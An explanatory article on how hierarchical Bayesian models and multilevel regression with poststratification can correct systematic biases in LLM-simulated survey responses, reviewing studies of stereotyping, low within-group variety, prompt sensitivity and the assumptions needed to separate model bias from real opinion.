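# Correcting Language-Model Biases in Simulated Survey Responses with Hierarchical Bayesian Models

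## What is a simulated survey, and what does a hierarchical Bayesian model do with one?

A simulated survey is an opinion survey in which a large language model answers in place of people. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word of a passage; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers and pollsters use LLMs because they are cheap and fast and can produce answers for groups that are hard to reach with an ordinary survey. But the answers are wrong in systematic ways. One way to correct them is with a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical model that estimates opinion in many small groups at once and uses data from all of them to make each estimate more stable. Pollsters had used such models for about two decades before the first simulated surveys.

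A simulated response is a survey answer that a language model produces for a described or real person. A silicon sample is a set of simulated responses, one for each of many people. A profile is the information the model receives about the person, from a few demographic facts to a record of their social-media posts.

Silicon samples have already reached newspapers and campaigns. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes how the American news site Axios cited a figure on trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls AI-generated personas. The article did not at first disclose that the figure came from AI personas, and critics objected. Established polling firms are moving in the same direction. YouGov bought the synthetic-response company Yabble in 2024, and Savanta now sells its clients "Virtual Personas". The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association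 for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) still defines a respondent as a human being.

### How a language model answers a survey

A language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats. To simulate a survey answer, a researcher writes a prompt containing a profile, a question and the permitted answers. The continuation contains the choice, which a short script records in a table, and the process repeats with the next profile. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls this one-at-a-time routine, with the model reset after each set of prompts, slow silicon sampling. Fast silicon sampling requests a large batch of answers in a single elaborate prompt. Most researchers have used the slow method.

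*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) contains a typical prompt. It begins with a general instruction to simulate people with certain characteristics for a survey study, then describes a married woman between 35 and 44 who lives in a Mexican city, speaks Spanish at home, was born in Mexico and finished upper secondary school. The language model returns the number of an answer option.

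Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each real participant in several large American surveys, including the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The backstories described politics, race, sex, income and age in sentences like "Politically, I am a strong Republican". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text. In one test, it listed four words to describe supporters of a party. Human judges who saw these lists mixed with lists by real people guessed that a human wrote 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 per cent of the human lists.

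Let V be a person's vote and B the backstory. The overall vote share that a language model implies is the sum, over all backstories, of P(V given B) times P(B). The model's own P(B), the mix of backstories, is wrong because the people who write most of the internet's text are not representative of a country. Argyle and colleagues therefore borrowed the traits of real people from a nationally representative survey, which replaced the model's mix with the survey's. The accuracy of the simulated vote share then depends on P(V given B), that is, on whether the model answers for a given kind of person as such people would answer for themselves.

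A demographic profile gives a language model little information about a person. Two women with the same age, schooling and home town get the same prompt, so the model can only answer from its general picture of such women. Richer profiles make the simulated answers more accurate. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, review work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues on 1,052 American adults. With demographic facts alone, the simulated responses matched 60.4 per cent of the answers that these people had given to the General Social Survey. With interview transcripts and other survey answers in the profile, the figure rose to 72.8 per cent. People who took the survey twice gave the same answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so there was little room for further improvement.

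Social-media posts are another source of rich profiles, and a cheaper one than interviews. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, polled Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign without asking them anything. His software searched X, formerly Twitter, for people who had recently posted about the candidates or a trending topic. It excluded bots, organisations, and accounts with no location or one outside the United States. For each remaining user, it collected the self-description and recent posts, 20 for people who talk about politics and 40 for the others, and passed them to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Cerina prompted the model to choose the most likely category for attributes such as age, sex, income and vote. The model had to write an explanation before each choice, so that the choice would follow from some reasoning.

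In this role, which Cerina calls a neutral annotator, the language model reads evidence about a user and fills in a form instead of answering as the user. Cerina and Duch (2025) argue for the same design in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* because it limits the errors the model can introduce. The people are real and chose their own words, so the model can only mislabel them. Posts also give the model recent information. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, more than a year before the vote, so it could not have learned from a demographic profile how anyone felt about the 2024 candidates. These advantages depend on the posts being informative. Cerina admits that someone who writes only about football can be "totally enigmatic", and for such a user the model has to fall back on its assumptions about that type of person.

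### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Whatever the profiles contain, a simulated survey produces a table of answers. A Bayesian analysis can use these to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of women aged 30 to 39 who support some policy. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible value of that share is before the data arrive. The likelihood gives the probability of getting exactly the observed answers for each possible value. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given the answers.

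Suppose 10 women in this group respond and 7 say yes. The plain estimate is 70 per cent, but a single change of mind would move it by ten points. Suppose also that the prior centres on 50 per cent and carries the weight of 20 respondents, as if 20 earlier people had split evenly. The posterior estimate is then

(7 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 17/30, or about 57 per cent.

The ten actual answers get one third of the weight and the prior gets two thirds. Ten answers provide little information, so the posterior is wide, with 95 per cent of it between roughly 39 and 74 per cent. If 100 women respond and 70 say yes, the same prior gives (70 + 10) / (100 + 20), about 67 per cent, so the prior has much less effect on the estimate.

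This pull toward a common value is called partial pooling, or shrinkage, and it is stronger for groups with fewer answers. A group whose true figure is 70 per cent gets a worse estimate than its own answers would have given, but estimates improve on average because most small groups that look extreme do so partly by chance.

The 50 per cent and the weight of 20 used so far were arbitrary. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the prior's centre and weight from the data. It treats the shares in all the groups as draws from one common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread along with the shares. If the other groups in the survey are all close to 50 per cent, 7 out of 10 is probably luck. The prior might then weigh as much as 200 respondents, and the estimate falls to (7 + 100) / (10 + 200), or 51 per cent. If the other groups range from 10 to 90 per cent, the prior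 might weigh only as much as 2 respondents, and the estimate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67 per cent.

### From small groups to a whole population

Survey statisticians call a group that shares a combination of traits a cell. Cells get small quickly as traits are added. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) describes a national survey with 8,000 respondents, where crossing sex with seven age bands gives fourteen cells, the smallest with fewer than 250 people. Adding geography multiplies the number of cells. *Poststratification*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, has an example where 4 age brackets, 2 sexes, 5 income brackets and 50 states make 2,000 cells, and 5 levels of education raise that to 10,000. Most of those cells will contain few or no respondents.

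Regression avoids this problem by estimating the effect of each trait rather than the opinion of each cell. The same example needs 4 + 2 + 5 + 50 = 61 numbers instead of 2,000. A cell's opinion is the sum of a baseline and the effects of its traits.

Adding a few positive effects to a cell at 90 per cent could push it past 100, so analysts add effects on the logit scale instead. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A share of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, 70 per cent a logit of 0.85 and 90 per cent a logit of 2.2; shares below 50 per cent have negative logits. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so any sum of effects converts back into a share between 0 and 100 per cent. Adding 1 to the logit raises a cell at 50 per cent to 73, but a cell at 90 per cent only to 96.

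If the baseline is 0, being in one's thirties adds 0.3, being a woman adds 0.2 and living in a certain state subtracts 0.4, then the cell of women in their thirties in that state has a logit of 0.1, or about 52 per cent. The regression becomes multilevel, or hierarchical, when each family of effects has its own common distribution. The fifty state effects come from a bell curve around zero whose width is estimated from the data, the age effects from another, and so on. A state with three respondents gets an effect near zero, so the estimates for its cells rely on the effects of age, sex and income in the whole country. Even cells without a single respondent get an estimate. The basic model assumes that age has the same effect everywhere, and analysts who doubt this add terms for combinations of traits. The model is weaker for families with only two or three members, because their spread is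 hard to estimate from so few effects.

One more step turns the cell estimates into a figure for a population. Imagine a town with two cells, 6,000 people without a degree and 4,000 with one, and suppose the regression puts support at 40 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second. Weight each by its number of people:

(0.40 × 6,000 + 0.70 × 4,000) / 10,000 = 52 per cent.

If graduates had made up 80 of the 100 people in the sample, the raw average would have been 64 per cent. Reweighting the cells to match the population is called poststratification, and the whole procedure is called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. A Bayesian analysis repeats the weighting for each of many draws from the posterior, so the final figure reflects the uncertainty about every cell.

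The table of population counts is called the stratification frame. It must list every cell, and it can be very large. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023), a preprint on the 2020 election, used a frame of 117,844 cells that crossed state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote. The first row gives a count of 198.43 for Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64, without a degree, with a household income between $50,000 and $75,000, who had voted Republican. As the fractional count shows, frames are partly estimates. The census does not ask how people voted, so Cerina and Duch had to model that column from other data, and any error in it carries over into the result.

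### Where MRP comes from and why pollsters use it

Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined poststratification, an older technique, with a hierarchical model so that analysts could use far more cells than the classical methods allow. They tried the combination on American pre-election polls. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied it to polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared the estimates with state results. It did better than the models political scientists commonly used. They tested it on elections because the results are known, but mainly intended it for estimating each state's opinion on issues from national polls.

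Small groups are still the main reason for using a multilevel model. In a Korean media survey, Kim found that a multilevel model with 100 respondents estimated sex-by-age cells about as well as plain cell averages did with roughly 400. But Kim also cites a 2013 study in which Buttice and Highton compared 89 issues and found that the advantage of multilevel regression and poststratification depended on an adequate sample and on traits that predict opinion well.

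The other reason is that MRP can correct an unrepresentative sample, provided that the people in each cell who answer resemble those who do not. Wei Wang and colleagues applied it to a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 presidential election. About 93 per cent of their sample were men and 65 per cent were under 30, compared with 47 and 19 per cent of the electorate. After MRP, their estimates agreed with those of large representative polls. British pollsters adopted the method for seat-by-seat forecasts after YouGov used it in 2017 and predicted the winner correctly in 93 per cent of constituencies.

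### What changes when a language model gives the answers

In all of this work, the problem was that there were too few answers or that the respondents did not represent the population. The answers themselves were sound, or nearly so, since an Xbox user who said he would vote for Obama probably meant it.

Silicon samples with demographic profiles mostly avoid these problems, because a researcher can generate as many simulated responses as the budget allows and copy the mix of profiles from the census. But the answers given for a profile may be wrong, and weighting doesn't correct that. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even with an exact mix of sex, age and region cells, estimates stay biased if answers within the cells differ from those of real people.

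Weighting can even move an estimate further from the truth. Hou and Wang construct a population of two equal groups, in which 30 and 70 per cent say yes, so the true figure is 50 per cent. Their silicon sample takes 70 per cent of its profiles from the first group, and its simulated responses run ten points too high in both groups. The raw average is 52 per cent because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting the mix, as poststratification would, removes only the first error and raises the estimate to 60 per cent.

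LLM bias is the systematic difference between simulated and human answers, and drawing more simulated responses does not remove it. Hou and Wang work out a case in which 45 per cent of people would say yes and the language model says yes half the time. A 95 per cent interval contains the true figure 81.4 per cent of the time with 100 simulated responses, but only 10.9 per cent of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around 50 per cent instead of 45. A hierarchical model that gives more weight to cells with more responses would have the same problem, since the simulated responses in a large cell may all share the same bias.

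Social media profiles come from real people, but X users don't represent the population, so MRP is still needed to correct for who is in the sample. Cerina also uses it to correct bias in the simulated answers. Language models rely on stereotypes, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center study, finds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Shrinkage pulls group estimates together, so Cerina expects it to undo some of the exaggeration, helped by priors that encode which groups should be similar. Statisticians developed MRP for small, unrepresentative samples of human answers, where shrinkage reduces random error. Here the answers are plentiful, and shrinkage is meant to correct the language model's bias.

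## In what ways do simulated answers differ from human ones?

To correct LLM bias with a regression, a statistician has to give the bias a form that a regression can contain. Let human opinion in a group, on the logit scale, be a + b, where a is the baseline, also called the intercept, and b is the combined effect of the group's traits. Simulated opinion often follows a similar formula with the wrong numbers:

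simulated logit = (a + d) + k × b

d shifts all groups by the same amount, and k stretches or squeezes the differences between them. Suppose a is 0 and two groups have effects of 0.4 and −0.4, so that about 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other say yes. With d = 0.3 and k = 2.5, the simulated shares are 79 and 33 per cent. The gap grows from 20 points to about 45, and the average rises from 50 to 56 per cent. d differs from question to question, and it can change with the prompt, the model version and the date. The simulated spread of answers within a group can also be wrong.

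### A wrong overall level

Verasight, an American survey company, has published a series of reports comparing simulated responses with its own polls. It sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing, though its reports also include questions on which they did well. For *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) gave GPT-5 the profiles of 1,500 real respondents. Each profile included demographic facts, party, ideology, whether official records showed that the person had voted in 2024, and the person's opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs. On a question about whether most undocumented immigrants should get a path to legal status or face deportation, the simulated result differed from the poll's by 11.3 points.

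When a question has only two options, such an error shifts the whole result toward one side. Near 50 per cent, it corresponds to a d of about 0.46. Errors of this size are common. Hou and Wang cite a 2026 study by Chapekis and colleagues, who repeated three questionnaires from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and found an average error of roughly 12 points over nearly 300 questions.

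### Wrong differences between groups

The most detailed measurements of stereotyping come from *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark published in July 2026. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each group, they calculated how much of the variation in answers the group label explains. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated responses it explained up to 67 per cent. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 per cent for people and 60 to 69 per cent for the models.

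Simulated answers exaggerate the differences between groups, which can lead to wrong decisions. With Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. The group that most strongly supported a view in the simulation differed from the one among real respondents in half of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

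Chen and colleagues also compared the models with statistical methods that use no language model. They fitted these to half of the human respondents and tested them on people from the other half. The simplest useful method was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9 per cent of individual answers correctly. The best language model only matched it, and a logistic regression reached 62.2 per cent. On the international survey, the table got 38.8 per cent, while the four language models got between 17.0 and 24.9 per cent when asked for a single answer. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the ranking. The table therefore predicted individual answers at least as well as the language models on both surveys, but it needs human answers to the same question and they do not.

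Simulations can also understate how lopsided a group's opinions are. In the fourth experiment of *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built what they considered the strongest pipeline they could, called THESEUS. It drew 1,000 real profiles from census microdata and used regressions on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to add a likely party, ideology and past vote to each. It then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of every answer. Across 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated party groups were too close to an even split, so k was below 1. The pipeline may be partly responsible, because it predicted party, ideology and vote with separate regressions, which could have produced more Democrats with conservative views than really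 exist.

In a third setting the group differences were about right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about their work. They changed one fact in a profile, such as whether the person was a manager, and measured how far the simulated answers moved. Changing the job role moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. For education the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. The human sample is small, so these comparisons are rough. The size of simulated group differences still matters for a hierarchical model, because shrinkage would reduce the errors that Chen and colleagues found but make the party estimates from THESEUS worse.

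Simulated experiments show a similar pattern. In a survey experiment, researchers show people different versions of a text and measure the effect as the difference in their answers. Hou and Wang reanalysed 2,256 such effects with both human and GPT-4 estimates. In scenario experiments from psychology and management, GPT-4's effect was larger in size than the human one in 68.4 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 60.1 to 76.1). In text-based survey experiments on Americans, the figure was 52.9 per cent (44.7 to 61.0), an interval that includes the 50 per cent expected if neither source tended to give larger effects.

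Ashokkumar and colleagues, who assembled the survey experiments, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the observed effects, but a calibration slope of 0.56. On average, a forecast effect of 10 points corresponded to a real effect of 5.6 points. The forecasts were therefore good for ranking texts but poor for deciding how many people a real experiment would need. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. When they replicated six published studies with five language models, the simulated respondents sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but did poorly on its size and on differences between subgroups.

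### Too little variety within a group

Real people with the same profile disagree with each other. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested whether simulated people do too. The researchers used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they prompted GPT-4o-mini twenty times to answer as one member of the group. In many cases all twenty answers were identical. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.423 lower than that of the human answers.

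They then asked the model, in a single prompt, what share of the group would choose each option. The standard deviation was slightly too high, by 0.042, but the simulated distribution was closer to the human one than with repeated prompting in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. Repeated prompting did better mainly where the real group was nearly unanimous.

For answers on a scale, a hierarchical model has a separate parameter for the spread within groups, and simulated responses that vary too little would make its estimate too small. For a yes-or-no question, the spread depends on the share who say yes, so too little variety makes that share wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would say yes. If the language model always returns the most likely answer for each group, the simulated shares are 100 per cent and 0. The gap between the groups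 grows from 20 points to 100, even though the model is right about which answer is more common in each.

Asking for a single answer may cause some, but not all, of the stereotyping in the July 2026 benchmark. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for probabilities instead, the median excess in how much group labels explained, compared with human answers, fell from 13.6 to 5.4 points on the international survey. For Sonnet 4.6 it only fell from 10.7 to 10.3, even though the simulated totals came much closer to the human ones. Asking for probabilities can therefore correct the overall spread of answers while leaving the differences between groups too large.

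Each simulated person's answers also vary too little from one question to the next. In the Lithuanian questionnaires, the standard deviation of one person's answers was 1.19 for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which simulated respondents answered too consistently or failed to reproduce the correlations between survey questions. When a question allows several answers, the models tend to select only the obvious ones. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, found that GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of 77 options in such questions, including one that 40 per cent of real respondents had chosen.

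### Errors that change from question to question

Morris and Leff compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 American adults on 52 questions submitted by members of the polling and market-research industries, after excluding multiple-answer questions. The average error per answer option was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. On individual questions, it ranged from 2.5 points for whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable to 33 for whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. The model did best where party loyalty predicts the answer and the press has covered the subject at length. It did much worse at simulating personal experience, such as having received poor medical care.

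THESEUS had the same weakness, answering well only the questions that pollsters already ask every week. It missed by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections and by 2.1 points on approval of Trump, close to the difference between two ordinary polls of 1,000 people. But it missed by 10.1 points on voting for a candidate from a new party and by 11.0 points on a trade-off between tax cuts and social spending.

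Across the 52 questions, an option that was 10 points more popular than another among real respondents was on average only 8.2 points more popular in the simulation. The simulation overestimated how common rare answers were and underestimated common ones. This error is in the totals, and the simulation can still exaggerate differences between groups.

A statistical model needs a separate value of d for each question. A hierarchical model can treat these values as draws from a common distribution, as it does with state effects. If that distribution is wide, the error on one question is a poor predictor of the error on another, and a correction tuned on one result can make others less accurate. In the 2025 report by Morris and colleagues, the set-up that came within one point on congressional voting intention was the least accurate of the four on approval of Trump.

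### Prompts, model versions and dates

Some prompt edits that carry no information also change the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues reversed only the order of the answer options. This changed 9.8 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8 per cent of Haiku 4.5's on the American survey, and 14.3 and 22.6 per cent on the international survey. Running an identical prompt twice on the American survey changed only 1.1 and 2.6 per cent. Rewriting the list of demographic facts as a sentence changed about 9 per cent of answers.

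Shifts like these can change a poll's result. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) put the facts in 200 profiles into 100 random orders and asked GPT-3.5 about 30 policies each time. Support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent, depending only on the order. Newer models than GPT-3.5 may be steadier, but the Claude results show that the problem persists.

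A hierarchical model can account for variation between prompts if the researcher runs several versions of the prompt. With only one version, it can't estimate that variation, so its uncertainty interval will be too narrow and any correction will hold only for that prompt.

Replacing the language model changes the errors too, and newer models are not reliably better. Shor and colleagues compared answers from about 30 models with those of more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study on the same 30 policies. The table gives the median error in points for four of the models, for the whole population and by party.

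| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched its predecessor on the whole population and was clearly worse on both parties. GPT-5 mini was better than GPT-3.5 on Republicans and worse on independents. In the July 2026 benchmark, the more capable Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. The larger Llama gave far more accurate individual answers than the smaller one, but on the international survey it stereotyped the most of the four models when asked for single answers. Researchers who have measured one model's errors therefore have to measure them again after an upgrade.

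Opinion also moves after a model's training ends. THESEUS's largest error across its 16 questions, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. On another new subject, whether military operations against Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money, the error was only 4.6 points, perhaps because party loyalty determined most of the answers.

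Adding current news to the profiles made the answers to most questions less accurate, because the simulated people all moved toward the national figures in the news summary. Morris and colleagues got better results by having a language model research each question and estimate the national result, then shifting every simulated person's probabilities by the same amount on the logit scale until the total was halfway to that estimate. This changes d but not the differences between groups, so it can't correct for an event that changed one group's opinion more than another's.

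Few researchers have directly measured the effect of time. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) sets out one way to do it. It uses a survey of computer-security staff, run nearly every year from 2017 to 2025, and several models, including GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in 2021. If GPT-3.5's simulated answers match the surveys before that date but diverge afterwards, the likely cause is outdated training data.

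### Why more simulated responses do not help, and how errors cancel

The expected squared error of a simulated average is the variance of single answers divided by the number of responses, plus the square of the bias, so collecting more responses does not remove the bias. Suppose the bias is 5 points on a yes-or-no question near 50 per cent, where single answers have a standard deviation of 50 points. The typical error is √(50²/100 + 5²), or 7.1 points, with 100 responses, 5.2 with 1,000 and 5.0 with 100,000. In THESEUS, going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 similarly reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

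Asking the same profiles repeatedly helps even less, because it averages out only the variation in each profile's answers. A researcher with 100 profiles and 1,000 answers from each still has the random error from choosing those 100 profiles, which only adding new profiles would reduce.

A small error in a national total does not show that the bias is small. In the example of two equal groups that Hou and Wang constructed, the total was only 2 points too high although each group was 10 points too high. The two errors behind that total can be calculated separately. The first group had 20 points too many of the profiles and the second 20 too few, and their simulated shares were 40 and 80 per cent, so the wrong mix contributes

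0.20 × 40 − 0.20 × 80 = −8 points,

and the wrong answers contribute

0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 10 = +10 points.

Errors can also cancel out in the national figure, even when the mix of profiles is exactly right. If the true figures for two equally sized groups are 30 and 70 per cent, and the language model gives 50 per cent for both, the national figure of 50 per cent is correct. But the first group's figure is 20 points too high and the second's is 20 points too low, so the real 40-point difference between them disappears.

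When models simulate real polls, they can be close on the total and far off for particular groups. In Verasight's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini's estimate of Trump's approval was off by about 4 points for the whole population, by about 15 points on average among Black and Hispanic respondents, and by as much as 30 points in the smallest groups. The model predicted approval for about 20 per cent of the people who disapproved of Trump. A 2024 comparison with the American National Election Studies, which Hou and Wang review, found the same pattern in older models: the average answers were close, but 48 per cent of the regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones. A silicon sample's total can therefore match an election result or a national poll even when every group estimate is wrong, and detecting this takes human answers from the groups themselves.

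## What must be assumed before the bias can be separated from real opinion?

Take a single cell for which a researcher has simulated responses and nothing else. On the logit scale, let θ be the true opinion of the people in the cell, δ the LLM bias and s the simulated opinion. Then

s = θ + δ

In terms of the earlier formula, δ equals d + (k − 1) × b, the overall shift plus the amount stretching adds to the group's own effect. If 69 per cent of the simulated responses are yes, s is 0.8. True opinion could then be 0.8 with no bias, 0 with a bias of 0.8, or 1.5 with a bias of −0.7. All three combinations produce the same share of yes responses, so drawing more simulated responses can't show which is right.

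Hou and Wang make the same point without relying on the logit scale. Two human populations can have the same mix of traits but different opinions, and a researcher who has only this mix and the simulated responses would see identical data for both. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, say that it is impossible to draw inferences about real people from synthetic data without assumptions that link the two.

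### How the priors divide the sum

A Bayesian model gives an estimate anyway, because the priors for θ and δ divide the sum between them. Suppose both priors are bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before seeing any data, the researcher then thinks that support in the cell probably lies between 27 and 73 per cent and that the bias could be just as large. With so many simulated responses that s is almost exactly 0.8, the posterior for θ has

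mean = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) × 0.8 = 0.4

standard deviation = √(0.5² × 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²)) = 0.35

The estimate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 43 to 75. Adding simulated responses hardly narrows this interval, since the standard deviation falls only from 0.37 with 100 responses to 0.35 with 100,000. If the researcher leaves δ out, the model treats all of s as opinion and the interval keeps shrinking as responses are added. The table compares the two models when 69 per cent of the simulated responses are yes.

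| Simulated responses | Estimate with a bias term (95% interval) | Estimate without one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% (41 to 75) | 66% (57 to 74) |
| 1,000 | 60% (43 to 75) | 69% (66 to 71) |
| 100,000 | 60% (43 to 75) | 69.0% (68.7 to 69.3) |

If true support is 60 per cent, the interval from the model without a bias term contains that value with 100 responses but not with 1,000. Tan and Zrnic found this kind of error using simulated answers to questions from the American National Election Studies that ask people to rate a party or social group from 0 to 100. Intervals computed as if the simulated answers were human were too narrow and missed the true averages.

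The 60 per cent in the table depends on the two priors being equally wide. A hierarchical model normally estimates such widths from the data, but simulated responses from many cells only show how much s varies. If its variance across cells is 0.50, opinion and bias may contribute 0.25 each, as in the example, but a split of 0.49 and 0.01, or the reverse, would fit the simulated responses equally well. The estimate for the cell is 60 per cent if opinion and bias vary equally, 69 per cent if nearly all the variation is opinion, and 50 per cent if nearly all of it is bias. A structured prior can separate the two only if opinion and bias follow different patterns, for example if opinion changes smoothly with age and the bias doesn't, and that is itself an assumption about the bias.

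Election forecasters have the same problem with human polls. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) describes the forecasting model that Gelman and others built with *The Economist*. On the logit scale, a state poll's result is real support plus noise and errors for the state, polling company, interview method and type of voter polled. Polls by different companies show how the companies differ. But if every poll in an election year misses in the same direction, the polls alone can't show how large the miss is, and the model starts by assuming that such errors average zero.

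In 2016, the economic and political indicators in the model pointed to a close race, while the polls had the Democrat well ahead. How far the forecast moves toward the polls depends partly on how strongly shifts in all the states are correlated in the model. The forecasters set the strength of that correlation using a weight of three quarters, which they chose by judgement.

Using several language models has the same limit. If one gives 0.8 for a cell and another gives 0.5, their biases differ by 0.3 and at least one model is wrong. Averaging many models would remove the bias only if their errors were independent and centred on zero. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. So the models don't share all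 their errors, but they learned from much the same text, and averaging does not remove any error they do share.

### Human answers

Human answers separate θ from δ because they depend on θ and not on δ. Suppose 100 people from the cell answer the question and half say yes. With the same priors, the estimate of θ falls from 0.4 to about 0.1, which corresponds to 52 per cent saying yes, and its standard deviation halves to 0.17. The rest of s, about 0.7, is the estimated bias.

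The correction depends on the human answers being accurate. If those answers are 0.2 too high on the logit scale, the estimated bias will be 0.2 too low and the corrected figure 0.2 too high. Hou and Wang list gaps in coverage, nonresponse and poorly measured answers as possible causes. They recommend comparing the simulation with humans who answered the same questionnaire and keeping the survey's weights. Without the weights, the comparison reflects only the people who completed the survey, who may differ from the population.

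### Cells and questions without human answers

Researchers mostly want simulated responses where they have no human ones, so they need to assume that the bias there resembles the bias they measured elsewhere. The simplest such assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cells' biases would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. A cell's label then carries no information about whether its bias is large or small. A hierarchical model makes this assumption when it treats the biases of all cells as draws from one common distribution.

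A researcher can instead assume that the bias depends on a trait in a known way, which can change the corrected estimate a great deal. Suppose a calibration sample shows a logit bias of 0.6 for people in their thirties, 0.4 for those in their forties and 0.2 for those in their fifties, but includes nobody in their seventies. If the age groups are exchangeable, the best guess for the missing group is the average, 0.4. If the bias falls in a straight line with age, the best guess is −0.2. Subtracting the bias from a simulated logit of 0.5 for people in their seventies gives 0.1 (52 per cent) under exchangeability and 0.7 (67 per cent) under the straight line. With only three age groups and some random error in each, a researcher can hardly tell from the calibration sample which assumption is right. Kim assumed a straight line in age for the Korean media survey, and warns that such a correction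 carries over to a missing group only if the real bias has that form.

The evidence is mostly against simple exchangeability between groups. Across all questions, Ratto's three models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' separate answers for each group. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar problem with digital twins, simulated respondents that the Pew Research Center built from its panel members' demographics and earlier answers. The twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A researcher who calibrated on white Democrats and applied the correction to Black Republicans would probably leave much of the bias in place.

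A hierarchical model can partly account for differences in bias between groups by including education, race and party as predictors of the bias. Exchangeability then only has to hold among cells that are alike in those traits. But the calibration sample must contain enough people from the groups with unusual biases, and these groups are often small.

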